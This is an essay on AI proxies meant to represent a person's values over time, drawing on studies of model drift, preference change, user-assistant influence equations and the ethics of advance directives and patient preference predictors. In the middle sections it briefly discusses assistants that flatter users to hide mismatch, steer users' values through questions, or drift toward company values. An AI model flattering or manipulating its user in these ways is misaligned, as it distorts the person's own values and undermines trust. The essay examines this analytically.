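A proxy's answers can change even when its instructions stay the same. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that the same prompt to ChatGPT gave significantly different results over a three-month period.

Park and colleagues simulated the same 1,052 people with GPT-4o and then with Opus 5.5, so their results show what replacing the model once can do. With Opus 5.5, every type of agent matched between 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points more survey answers, and the agents repeated their own answers more consistently. A GPT-4o agent built from an interview gave the same answer twice only 79% of the time, so trustees who asked it a question again would often have got a different answer.

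But the new agents were also more alike. The answers of agents built from interviews had 93% of the participants' spread with GPT-4o and 84% with Opus 5.5. An upgrade can therefore make proxies more accurate on average and still make an unusual person seem more ordinary. (The researchers changed the prompts as well, so the model may not explain all of the difference.)

Average accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed. A gain of four points could mean that 4% of the answers went from wrong to right and the rest stayed the same, or that 14% became right and 10% became wrong. Wilma's trustees would want to know about that 10%, especially if it included her views on privacy.

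People could check whether a model's values had changed by putting the same few hundred questions to the old and new versions and reading every answer that differed. This would work only if the questions touched on the value that had changed. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a similar method for AI agents in general, with a profile of each version's behavior and continued monitoring for drift.

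Another option is to store the model itself so that it never has to be replaced, which is possible when its developer publishes the weights. Park and colleagues tested one such model, Qwen3.5-27B. Without special training, it matched 69.0% of the survey answers, compared with 72.8% for Opus 5.5. Training it on other participants' answers to the same questions raised Qwen's score to 75.2%. Such training would be risky for Wilma's proxy, because only people alive in 2056 could answer questions about a 2056 implant, and their values could enter the proxy along with their answers.

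### What a refresh can and can't fix

The usual remedy for drift within a conversation is to remind the model of the persona at regular intervals. Lin and colleagues tested a system in which a separate step updates a stored profile every ten turns, and the model writes its next replies from that profile and the recent conversation. They compared this with giving the model a fixed opening prompt followed by the full conversation.

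In 100-turn conversations with eight fictional characters, another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the replies fitted the character. The refreshed versions averaged 4.48 and the fixed ones 3.61. Lin and colleagues also had seven agents with assigned personalities play Werewolf, a game of accusation and persuasion, for 100 turns. The refresh kept three of the four models closer to the assigned traits. GPT-4o-mini improved most, as its average deviation from those traits fell from 0.036 to 0.008, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse, rising from 0.013 to 0.015. Some of the benefit may have come from giving the model less old conversation to read.

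This kind of refresh also rewrites the profile to include beliefs and preferences from the recent conversation. That makes sense when a living user has expressed them. If the person is dead, as with griefbots, the new beliefs can come only from the proxy or its users, so a fixed-values proxy should instead reload a profile that no conversation can change.

Even then, a refresh only keeps the proxy close to its profile. Suppose Wilma's developers misread her interviews and gave the exposure of Anton's memories a weight of 12 instead of 30. For the 2049 implant, which had a 50% chance of exposing them, the proxy would value paying at 10 − 0.5 × 12, or +4, instead of the correct −5. Each refresh would restore the weight of 12, so the proxy would recommend the implant every time the trustees asked.

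Judging by Lin and colleagues' own figures, such mistakes can be much larger than drift. When their system inferred personality traits from people's social media posts, its best average error was 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst average drift in the Werewolf games was 0.036, apparently on the same scale. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests with fictional roles don't show that a proxy would be faithful to a real person. A proxy that matches Wilma's profile can still be wrong about her because, unlike a fictional character, she may have values that the profile leaves out.

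## AI assistants that learn a living user's changing values

An AI assistant that works for one living person for years can follow a tracking policy, so its developers don't have to freeze her values or guess how they will change. They still have to decide how fast the assistant learns, and it may change her values while learning them.

### A user and an assistant that pull on each other

Three Google DeepMind researchers, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero, describe this situation with two equations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Their simulations have 1,000 users and 60 dimensions of values, but one user and one dimension are enough to see how the model works. Suppose the dimension is how willing someone is to share personal information. V is the user's position on it and M is the assistant's estimate of V. E, the "environment", is the position that would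 serve her best under present conditions. At each step:

Change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Change in M = λ(V − M)

The learning rate λ is the share of the gap between V and M that the assistant closes at each step. Similarly, w is the share of the gap between E and V that the user closes at each step, as she learns from experience which values work for her. The assistant's influence on her is α, which draws her back toward M because the assistant talks to her according to M, an estimate based on her past.

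Now let the environment move at a steady speed v. After a while, V and M move at that speed too, each some way behind. M can move at speed v only if λ(V − M) = v, which gives the gap between the user and the assistant:

V − M = v / λ

Substituting this into the first equation gives the user's lag behind the environment, and adding the gap gives the assistant's lag:

E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

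E − M = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ) + v / λ

The default settings are α = 0.1, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and the environment moves 0.002 per step. Without an assistant, the user would trail the environment by 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04. The default assistant trails the user by 0.02, so it pulls her back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step. This pull equals the environment's movement and doubles her lag to 0.08. If λ falls to 0.01, the assistant trails her by 0.2 and pulls her back by ten times the environment's movement, which raises her lag to 0.44.

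The last column of the table, calculated from the same equations, shows how long she would take to move 90% of the way to a new position if the environment jumped there all at once.

| Assistant | Gap between user and assistant | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Steps to make 90% of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 | – | 46 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 98 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 608 |
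| λ = 0 (frozen) | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Never (she stops a third of the way) |

In the frozen case, M never moves, and the user follows the environment at w / (α + w) = 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, of its speed. After 500 steps, the environment has moved by 1.0 and the user by 0.33.

She may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, how much she relies on the assistant depends on how far its estimate is from her own values, not on how far either is from the environment. At the default settings she would hand it 99.8% of her tasks, although it has doubled her lag. With λ at 0.01 she would still hand it 82%, or 96% if it flattered her enough to hide four fifths of the mismatch. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

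These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they don't predict anyone's life. A step has no fixed length in days or years, and the values of α and w are assumptions. The model also keeps α at 0.1 even when the user has almost stopped using the assistant, though a real person could stop entirely. And because M always trails V, the assistant can only pull her toward her past. The paper's proof that any increase in α makes things worse follows largely from that assumption, but a real assistant might also tell her about something new.

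### Whether keeping up is good

The model scores people by how close they are to the environment, so someone who lags is worse off by definition. On its scale from 0 to 1, a lag of 0.08 scores 0.99 and a lag of 0.44 scores 0.68.

But a person may be right to lag. Suppose insurers start charging more to customers who won't let a device record their homes. Sharing is now cheaper, so E moves toward sharing, and a woman who refuses pays more. In the model, her refusal is a failure to adapt, but she may think that the insurers are wrong and that someone has to hold out. Tomašev and colleagues concede that people should not follow some changes, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a strong tie to past values could protect people from them.

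If the change is harmful, the frozen assistant in the table is the best one. But it would protect her only because it never learns, and it would hold her back just as firmly from a change she had good reason to make. No value of λ can distinguish the two cases, but the user can, because she can look at the insurers' offer, reject it and say why. Her ability to do this is a large part of what a tracking policy gains from her being alive. The equations mostly leave it out, since E pulls her at the same rate whether or not she agrees with it.

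The paper's proposed remedy has the same difficulty. When the user's values fall behind the environment (E), the assistant would reduce its influence (α) and learn faster (λ). In a simulated shock, reducing α alone didn't work well, because the assistant's outdated estimate of her values pulled her back once α recovered. Raising λ at the same time prevented this. But the assistant would need an estimate of E, so somebody would have to judge which values would suit her best. The assistant would then reduce its pull toward her old values whenever she disagreed with that judgment. It seems safer for the assistant to respond to what she says about her own change of mind.

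A person's environment consists largely of other people, who may have assistants too. In an extension of the model, conditions partly follow what people already value. If they follow at a rate of 0.05, conditions change at half their original speed when nobody has an assistant, at a third when everyone has the default one, and at a twelfth when λ is 0.01.

### How often preferences change around life events

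Whether slow learning matters depends on how often users change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people through seven surveys over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as food and daily rhythms, and others were closer to values, such as attitudes to risk and planning. Participants also named something new they intended to do before the next survey, and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they rated those six again.

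The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 past or ongoing events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion. The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average, more than half the scale.

That is a lot of movement in two weeks, but much of it may not last. A three-point swing can reflect a passing mood, and the 17.5% includes swings that would have happened without the event. Participants had also picked six preferences they thought the event might affect. The panel studies looked for lasting change in attitudes and values and found far less. An assistant that treated every swing as a new value would often be wrong a month later.

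### How well models notice

Li and colleagues used these figures to generate six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. A life event sometimes changes a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. One simulated user, a restaurant owner, at first wants comforting stories when she is upset. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a boost of confidence before a radio debate, the model has to choose among five replies, one of which is the kind of story she used to want.

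Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had got wrong without seeing the conversations, so the obvious answer was usually incorrect.

All 25 models chose the outdated preference slightly more often than chance would predict. Outdated preferences made up 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. The models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. They mostly struggled to work out what the user wanted, whether or not it had changed.

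The strongest evidence that models have a specific problem with change comes from tests of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions. With the full history, they answered 28.5% and 63.5% correctly. Their scores fell slightly when the researchers removed everything except the relevant conversations, so the length of the record alone doesn't explain their errors. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

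Memory tools didn't help. A search for passages that resemble the question tends to miss the life event, because someone describing a fire doesn't mention how she likes people to comfort her. One standard search method found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, less than the 22.1% expected from random selection. When the two newer models took notes on the relevant conversations and answered from the notes, they did worse than when they read the conversations directly.

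It isn't clear that a good assistant should pass this test. People can usually guess the intended answer. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, most annotators picked the designated new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. But 59% of the benchmark's questions involve a changed preference, while in the human data more than four in five events brought no such change. An assistant that confidently inferred a new preference from every fire, promotion or divorce would do well on the benchmark but often misjudge real people, who may still have their old preference.

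### Acting on an old preference or asking about it

An assistant can instead ask its user what she now prefers, which a proxy of a dead person cannot do. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 500 dialogues in five languages, in which people chose between replies that handled a known preference in different ways. When the preference was well established, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When later remarks had made it doubtful, as when someone who likes savory food mentions exploring local bakeries, they chose that reply only 8.5% of the time. They mostly chose replies that asked an open question, checked whether the preference still held, or offered options. Even when the user had clearly changed her mind, people chose the reply that switched directly to the new preference only 26%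 of the time.

Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, acted mainly on the user's old preference in 59% of their replies when that preference was doubtful and in 52% when the user had revised it. They could pick out a suitable reply from four candidates more than 80% of the time, but produced one in only 37% of the doubtful cases and 48% of the revised ones. When told which approach to take, they took it 95% of the time. So the models were able to respond suitably but didn't do so by default. Prompts alone gave no consistent improvement, while training on people's choices helped somewhat.

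Agents that place orders and make bookings face the same problem with more at stake. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents arrange deliveries, restaurant visits and travel for 56 invented users. The users had more than 2,000 preferences in total, which appeared, disappeared or changed along the way. Among models tested without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, completing an average of 45.6% of tasks when it could see the user's full history and 42.7% when it relied on its own notes. It completed only 26.7% of tasks on all four attempts. These scores also reflect ordinary mistakes with tools, so they don't isolate the failure to keep up with a user, but they suggest that users should check what such an agent has bought.

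### Guardian angels

The essayist Gwern makes the most ambitious proposal for a tracking proxy in *Guardian Angels* (2025). A guardian angel is a language model that imitates one person's personality, values and preferences. It would learn from her emails, chats and other writing, then write drafts, supervise other AI agents, screen messages for scams and perhaps take part in politics on her behalf.

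Gwern's main complaint about current chatbots is that corrections don't last. A user can spend an hour explaining a mistake without changing the model's weights. The guardian angel he proposes would instead train on new text as it arrives. It could compare several versions of itself and ask the user the questions they answer differently. The user would get many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. Everything would go into a log that nobody can rewrite, so developers could retrain the guardian angel from the original record when a better model came out.

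This avoids the hardest problems of building an AI with good values. Gwern argues that drift only has to be slow enough not to matter much within one lifetime, and that the proxy can ask the user when it is unsure. In terms of the equations, the proposal amounts to a high λ and good questions. Both seem sensible, and the benchmark results support the questions especially, since one plain statement from the user helped more than any memory system.

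The proposal is less convincing on influence. Under Gwern's principle of "mental sovereignty", the proxy must not guide its user in any way that doesn't derive from her. Another principle is that it should help her develop. But the pull toward M in the DeepMind model derives from the user as she was some time ago, so a proxy could respect her sovereignty in Gwern's sense and still hold back her development.

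A proxy that wrote most of its user's work would also have weaker evidence of her values. Gwern aims for a hundredfold gain in productivity, with the proxy writing one to three finished essays a day for its user to approve. If the proxy then trained on the essays she approved, nearly all the new training text would be its own writing. Approving a paragraph is weaker evidence of someone's values than writing one, because people will accept many sentences they would never have thought of. A developer could reduce this problem by marking who wrote each line and giving the user's own words much more weight.

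Gwern planned to build a prototype guardian angel in the summer of 2026 from about a gigabyte of personal writing. By design, only the person it imitates could judge whether it worked, and Gwern expects a good one to make a poor demonstration for anyone else. Outsiders would struggle to tell a faithful proxy from one that had gradually persuaded its user to agree with it.

### The frozen self

Schrage argues in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* that we shouldn't start by assuming a user has one set of values at a time, as the discussion so far has done. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, he describes a person as several selves with conflicting preferences. He counts a dieter buying ice cream and the same dieter eating it at midnight as two selves. An agent that obeys its latest instruction serves whichever self gave it. His example is a finance chief who approves seventeen of an agent's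 recommendations after midnight and goes to bed. An assistant with a high λ would learn from those approvals that its user cares little about the details.

Schrage also rejects fixing the agent to the values that a user set out on a good morning. In his view, people make themselves who they are by committing to things and revising those commitments, so an agent that preserves a snapshot of her values "arrests the authorship". This would be wrong even if the snapshot was accurate at the time, because it would keep her from becoming anyone she hadn't already decided to be.

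His alternative is a charter, in which the user tells the agent how to treat her own changes of mind. Suppose she has ordered it to flag any supplier's price rise above 5%, and at 11 p.m. she tells it to let one through. The agent would point out the conflict and record it. For important decisions it would ask her what had changed: an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or her idea of success. She remains free to overrule her earlier self. The aim is to make the difference between "deliberate revision and unexamined drift" visible to her. (Drift here means a change in the person's own conduct that she hasn't thought about.)

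This record could be very valuable for a proxy that will outlast the person it represents. When Wilma said in 2038 that she now minded strangers reading her diary much less than she minded leaving her house, the proxy could have asked what had changed, then asked again a month later. Her trustees would then have her reasons and some evidence that her view didn't just reflect a bad week.

The charter still favors one of the user's selves, the one who deliberates away from temptation, and some people's most honest preferences may be those they express when tired. Schrage also acknowledges that people may not want this, and that constant reflection could spoil the unselfconscious parts of life. He would limit it to consequential decisions. He offers no data on whether charters work, but predicts that over the next decade people who use agents to avoid deliberating will grow measurably different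 from those who use them to deliberate.

### Whether an assistant that updates also steers

AI systems can influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. In both experiments, the AI leaned toward a particular view. These results show that α can be above zero, but they're weak evidence that a personal assistant pulls its user toward her past values.

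Even an assistant with no opinions can affect its user by asking her questions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people partly form their preferences while answering. For example, people are more likely to favor a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. Wilma's proxy could ask whether she still wants to keep her diary private, as she always has, or whether she would like the nurse to understand her better. The first question encourages her to keep the diary private, while the second encourages her to share it, and the proxy then records the answer it helped to produce.

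This kind of steering is hard to detect from within the relationship. In the DeepMind model, the gap between the user and the assistant is v / λ, which doesn't depend on α, so an assistant that strongly influences its user will seem to fit her exactly as well as one that has no influence.

An assistant that avoided all influence would be nearly useless. Kanwal and Tran discuss earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, who considered requiring an AI's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, and often few other actions would. Kanwal and Tran instead propose limits on influence. One is that the person, looking back with her final preferences, should endorse how things went. Someone whom an assistant has successfully manipulated will also endorse the result, so they add other limits,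 including a bound on manipulation and a requirement that her immediate wants, goals and deeper values don't come into growing conflict. Their formulas are a sketch, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure these quantities in a real user.

The worry about steering supports keeping α low, but it is still a poor argument for freezing. In the model, a frozen assistant holds its user back the most, followed by one that learns slowly. An assistant can learn a lot about its user's values while saying little about them, and it can ask open questions that don't remind her of her old answers. An assistant that learns very fast copies passing moods, so the best λ is probably somewhere in the middle.

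Developers could also check whether the assistant is influencing users' values. A person could interview users once a year with the assistant switched off, and developers could compare changes in their values with changes in similar people who don't use one. A randomized trial would be better. The cause of a change could decide whether Wilma's fund pays for the 2049 implant. If her weight on exposure fell from 30 to 18 because her views changed, the trustees should pay. If it fell because the proxy had spent a year recommending that a nurse read her diary, they have a much stronger case for restoring the weight to 30 and refusing to pay.

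### When there is nothing left to learn from

When the user dies, V disappears from the equations. The assistant can no longer learn from the difference V − M, and its developers have to decide what replaces it. If they replace it with nothing, M stops changing and the proxy has fixed values. If they let the assistant keep learning from whoever talks to it, the family's values replace the user's, as happens with griefbots. If they let it follow the environment at the rate she used to, they have an extrapolating proxy, which assumes she would have gone along with every change, including those she would have resisted.

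A fixed-values proxy would also keep whatever error the assistant had on the user's last day. With λ at 0.01, the assistant's estimate was 0.2 behind her values. She could have corrected that error while she was alive, but after her death it is permanent. A developer who expects the proxy to outlive its user therefore has a reason to make the assistant ask more questions in her later years, when a mature guardian angel would otherwise ask fewer.

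After the user dies, her assistant could also drift toward its developer's values. Tomašev and colleagues consider an assistant that is drawn toward both its user's values and a fixed set of company values, C. If the pull toward C is 0.01 per step (an invented figure) and the pull toward the user's values, λ, is 0.1, the assistant settles at 91% her values and 9% the company's while she is alive and her values hold steady. When she dies, only the pull toward C remains. After 230 steps, it would have removed 90% of the remaining difference between the assistant's values and the company's, without anyone deciding to change anything. Developers can prevent this by storing her profile where the company's training cannot alter it.

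The proxy continues to influence other people after she dies. If her daughter consults it as often as she once consulted a living assistant, the daughter is in the same position as the user in the table's frozen row, except that the values holding her back are her mother's.

The point at which a user can no longer correct her assistant's model of her values is easy to date if she dies, but harder to date if she develops dementia. She may keep talking to the assistant for years after she has lost the capacity to decide. It will keep learning from her, possibly without either detecting when her answers stop being reliable corrections to that model.

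## Deciding for patients who can no longer decide

Doctors and families had to choose between a person's earlier and present values long before anyone could build an AI proxy. For example, a woman may write at 65 that she wants no life support if she gets dementia, then have dementia at 80 and seem happy. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked the capacity to make key medical decisions when they were due.

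Doctors usually follow the values a patient held before losing the ability to decide. The reasons for doing so apply only partly to an AI proxy, because a patient with dementia can still enjoy things and suffer, while a dead person whom the AI represents can't.

### The usual order

An advance directive is an instruction a person leaves for a time when she can't decide for herself. It can name a surrogate to decide for her or state what she wants, such as no life support if she will never regain consciousness. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to make the decision the patient would have made in the present circumstances. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be good for her, often by asking what a reasonable person would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the prevailing order,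 in which the surrogate follows a directive if there is one, otherwise uses substituted judgment, and turns to best interests only if nobody knows enough about the patient's values.

Following a directive word for word resembles a quoting policy. Substituted judgment resembles a fixed-values policy, because the surrogate applies the patient's old values to new facts. None of the three standards requires the surrogate to forecast how the patient's values would have changed if she had stayed well.

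Directives come first partly for accuracy, but also because signing one is itself a decision, much like signing a contract. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". If a patient once wrote in an email that she would hate to live on a ventilator, that remark is only evidence of what she would decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* also divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. A better prediction helps only with the first part.

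### Dworkin and Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and he thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts a dilemma that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin based on her case. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she ever had dementia, and asked whether doctors should now let her die of something they could easily treat.

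In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues for following a directive that someone signed before developing dementia. He thinks we should respect people's choices, even those that seem bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let them do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. In his view, someone with serious dementia has lost the general capacity to shape her life by her values, so her present demands have no claim to respect as autonomous choices. But she had that capacity when she signed the directive, and used it to decide how her life as a whole should go. Dworkin calls the authority of that earlier decision "precedent autonomy".

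Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while competent, Dworkin would give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. If the accident that made him need blood also deranged him, Dworkin would withhold it. The difference is that only the competent man can revoke his earlier decision. Later regret doesn't explain it, since Dworkin would give the competent man blood even if he were certain to regret it the next day. Dworkin accepts that this has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads to live after refusing treatment in advance, a doctor who saves the patient may be acting humanely, but on Dworkin's view the doctor violates the patient's autonomy.

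In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin added that treating Margo would not serve her best interests. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying a novel, and critical interests in having what they value become a reality. If a sailor cares about preserving his wooden boat, Dworkin thought, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. In the same way, Margo's critical interest in avoiding a life with dementia would remain hers after she could no longer understand it.

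### Dresser's reply

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in 1986 that a treatment decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so it should serve the patient as they are now. She also argued that dementia may change someone's psychology so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the advance directive. Dworkin disagreed, but he conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity did not survive dementia. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, takes the moderate position that doctors should sometimes disregard directives meant to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

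The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions whether patients like Margo have lost as much as Dworkin assumes. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on it. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may no longer care about her independence but still care deeply about her family. If her memory is too poor for her to plan a visit to them, her surrogate can plan it for her. Jaworska argues that the values the woman still holds should guide her care.

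A defender of Dworkin could reply that dementia produces values that aren't really Margo's, as a hallucinogenic drug might. Carter takes this reply seriously but rejects the idea behind it, that a person's real values are those that fit the story of their whole life, because healthy people's lives also change direction. At 18, Carter was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, but later dropped the idea. Carter concludes that doctors should overrule directives like Margo's when a painless treatment would save the patient's life, though directives remain useful in harder cases.

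Dresser and her allies seem right about Margo, who has much to lose. Their objection is weak when a patient is permanently unconscious, because following the directive would take away nothing she could notice.

The dispute also matters for an assistant whose user develops dementia. On Dworkin's view, the assistant should stop updating her values once she has lost the general capacity to run her life, even if she is sometimes lucid. On Jaworska's view, it should keep learning what she cares about while taking her instructions less literally. Such an assistant would be harder to build because it would have to tell a new attachment from a moment of confusion.

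Dworkin limits precedent autonomy to actual past decisions that contemplated the patient's present situation, which would exclude most of what a proxy does. In one case, a family persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment partly because he had been vigorous and loved physical activity. Dworkin thinks such facts can help show what is in a patient's best interests, but that autonomy doesn't entitle others to shape the patient's life as they think would suit him. Wilma never considered memory implants, so neither a fixed-values proxy nor an extrapolating one could base its advice about them on precedent autonomy.

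### Parfit's young nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case that involves no illness. As *Parfit and the Russians* quotes it, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

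In Futility Closet's account, *Persons and Promises* (2016), his ideals do fade. When he inherits the land, he asks her to revoke the document and releases her from her promise. She thinks only the man she made the promise to could release her, and that he no longer exists.

The example shows that someone can regard his present values as part of who he is, and can have an understandable reason to protect them from his own later judgment. It doesn't show that the earlier values are better. Many readers probably side with the wife because they like what the young man wanted to do. If he had instead planned to evict the peasants and had made her promise to ignore him if he ever softened, the promise would have the same form, but few people would want her to keep it.

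It also doesn't settle whether the earlier self has authority over the later one. The older man is competent, like the Witness who begs for blood while in his right mind, so by Dworkin's reasoning his request is a new exercise of autonomy. Parfit's own view makes this authority a matter of degree. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) argues that a criminal deserves less punishment if his psychological connections to himself at the time of the crime have weakened, and that similar claims apply to commitments. On this view, the more the nobleman has changed, the less right he has to release his wife from a promise to the younger man, but the younger man also has less right to control the older man's life.

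A person who forbids her proxy to update is in an easier position than the nobleman. If Wilma had told her trustees to ignore any later version of the proxy whose values had changed, they could obey her without wronging an older Wilma, because no older Wilma exists.

### How well relatives know what a patient would choose

Substituted judgment depends on how well the surrogate knows what the patient would want. Researchers test this by describing illnesses to a competent person and asking what treatment she would want, then asking a relative to predict her answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate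 than those who would have been assigned by law. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either, and in several studies doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% for predictions of patients' wishes in scenarios involving cognitive impairment, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one of its studies, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, so discussion may sometimes help. But *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such discussions mostly make relatives less likely to say they don't know, which could do harm if their confidence increases more than their knowledge.

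Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates know a patient's wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered treatments for a stroke, and surrogates predicted 76.5% of the patients' choices. In one scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted 192 answers correctly, but always guessing "yes" would have been correct for 195. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios, so the surrogates did little better than chance at telling which patients wanted something unusual.

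### How long the preferences last

Patients also change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or treatment preferences at least once. An earlier review, cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, found that most patients' preferences were stable and about 30% changed.

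The number of times researchers asked may explain part of the difference. In the better studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, each additional round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their stated preferences, while the length of follow-up had no detectable effect. Suppose every patient has a settled preference but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. If researchers asked twice, 18% would appear to change their minds, and if they asked five times, 41% would, an increase of almost eight points per round even though no patient's underlying preference had changed.

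Other changes had identifiable causes. Patients who had recently been in the hospital became more likely to want to die at home, and those who misunderstood their prognosis became more likely to want aggressive treatment. In Jeffrey's model, these could be changes in patients' beliefs rather than their values. A proxy with fixed values could follow such changes if it received the medical facts. Hopelessness is harder to classify. One study linked it to a shift in patients' goals from extending life toward improving its quality, which might be a considered change of values or a symptom.

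Some priorities are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to extending life stayed stable in 61% of them, while the importance they gave to comfort stayed stable in 86%. No study in the review by Murali and colleagues lasted longer than six years, so the reviewed studies offer little evidence about a directive signed 20 years ago.

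### Predicting a patient's choice

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could replace a relative's guess. Their rule predicted that every patient would want lifesaving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates did better than their usual 68%. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so its success shows how similar most people's answers are.

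In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. A large survey would link people's treatment choices to characteristics such as age, education and religion, and an algorithm would use those links to estimate what a particular patient wanted. Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate: as an aid to discussion, as a default unless the surrogate objected, or as a default that only compelling evidence could override.

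Critics replied that treating a patient the way similar people want to be treated doesn't respect her own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called the P4 to meet this objection. Developers would train a language model on one patient's emails, medical records, social media posts and, ideally, her answers to questions about treatment. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family involved. The paper's example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most young women might refuse continued tube feeding, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

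*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, reports the first test of a predictor trained by machine learning. Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and aging to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time and predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did. One model used only demographic data, another added the kind of information found in medical records, and a third included more about individual preferences. None was a language model trained on one person's writing. Two of the models' developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a P4 could overcome its technical problems.

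*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement with an AI agent designed to help people plan their future care. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Swiss result, because people who see a sensible recommendation may agree with it even if they would have chosen something else on their own.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that 18 years after the first proposal, no clinical setting used a predictor. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they are still working on a prototype of the P4. They acknowledge that nobody can fully validate a P4, because a patient who has lost capacity can't confirm its prediction and one who recovers may have changed. Their best substitute is to test predictions on competent people, including some close to losing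 capacity.

### What the predictor should predict

The developers of a resuscitation predictor described on a BMJ blog how they struggled to decide whether it should predict the order in the patient's file, the order she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after talking.

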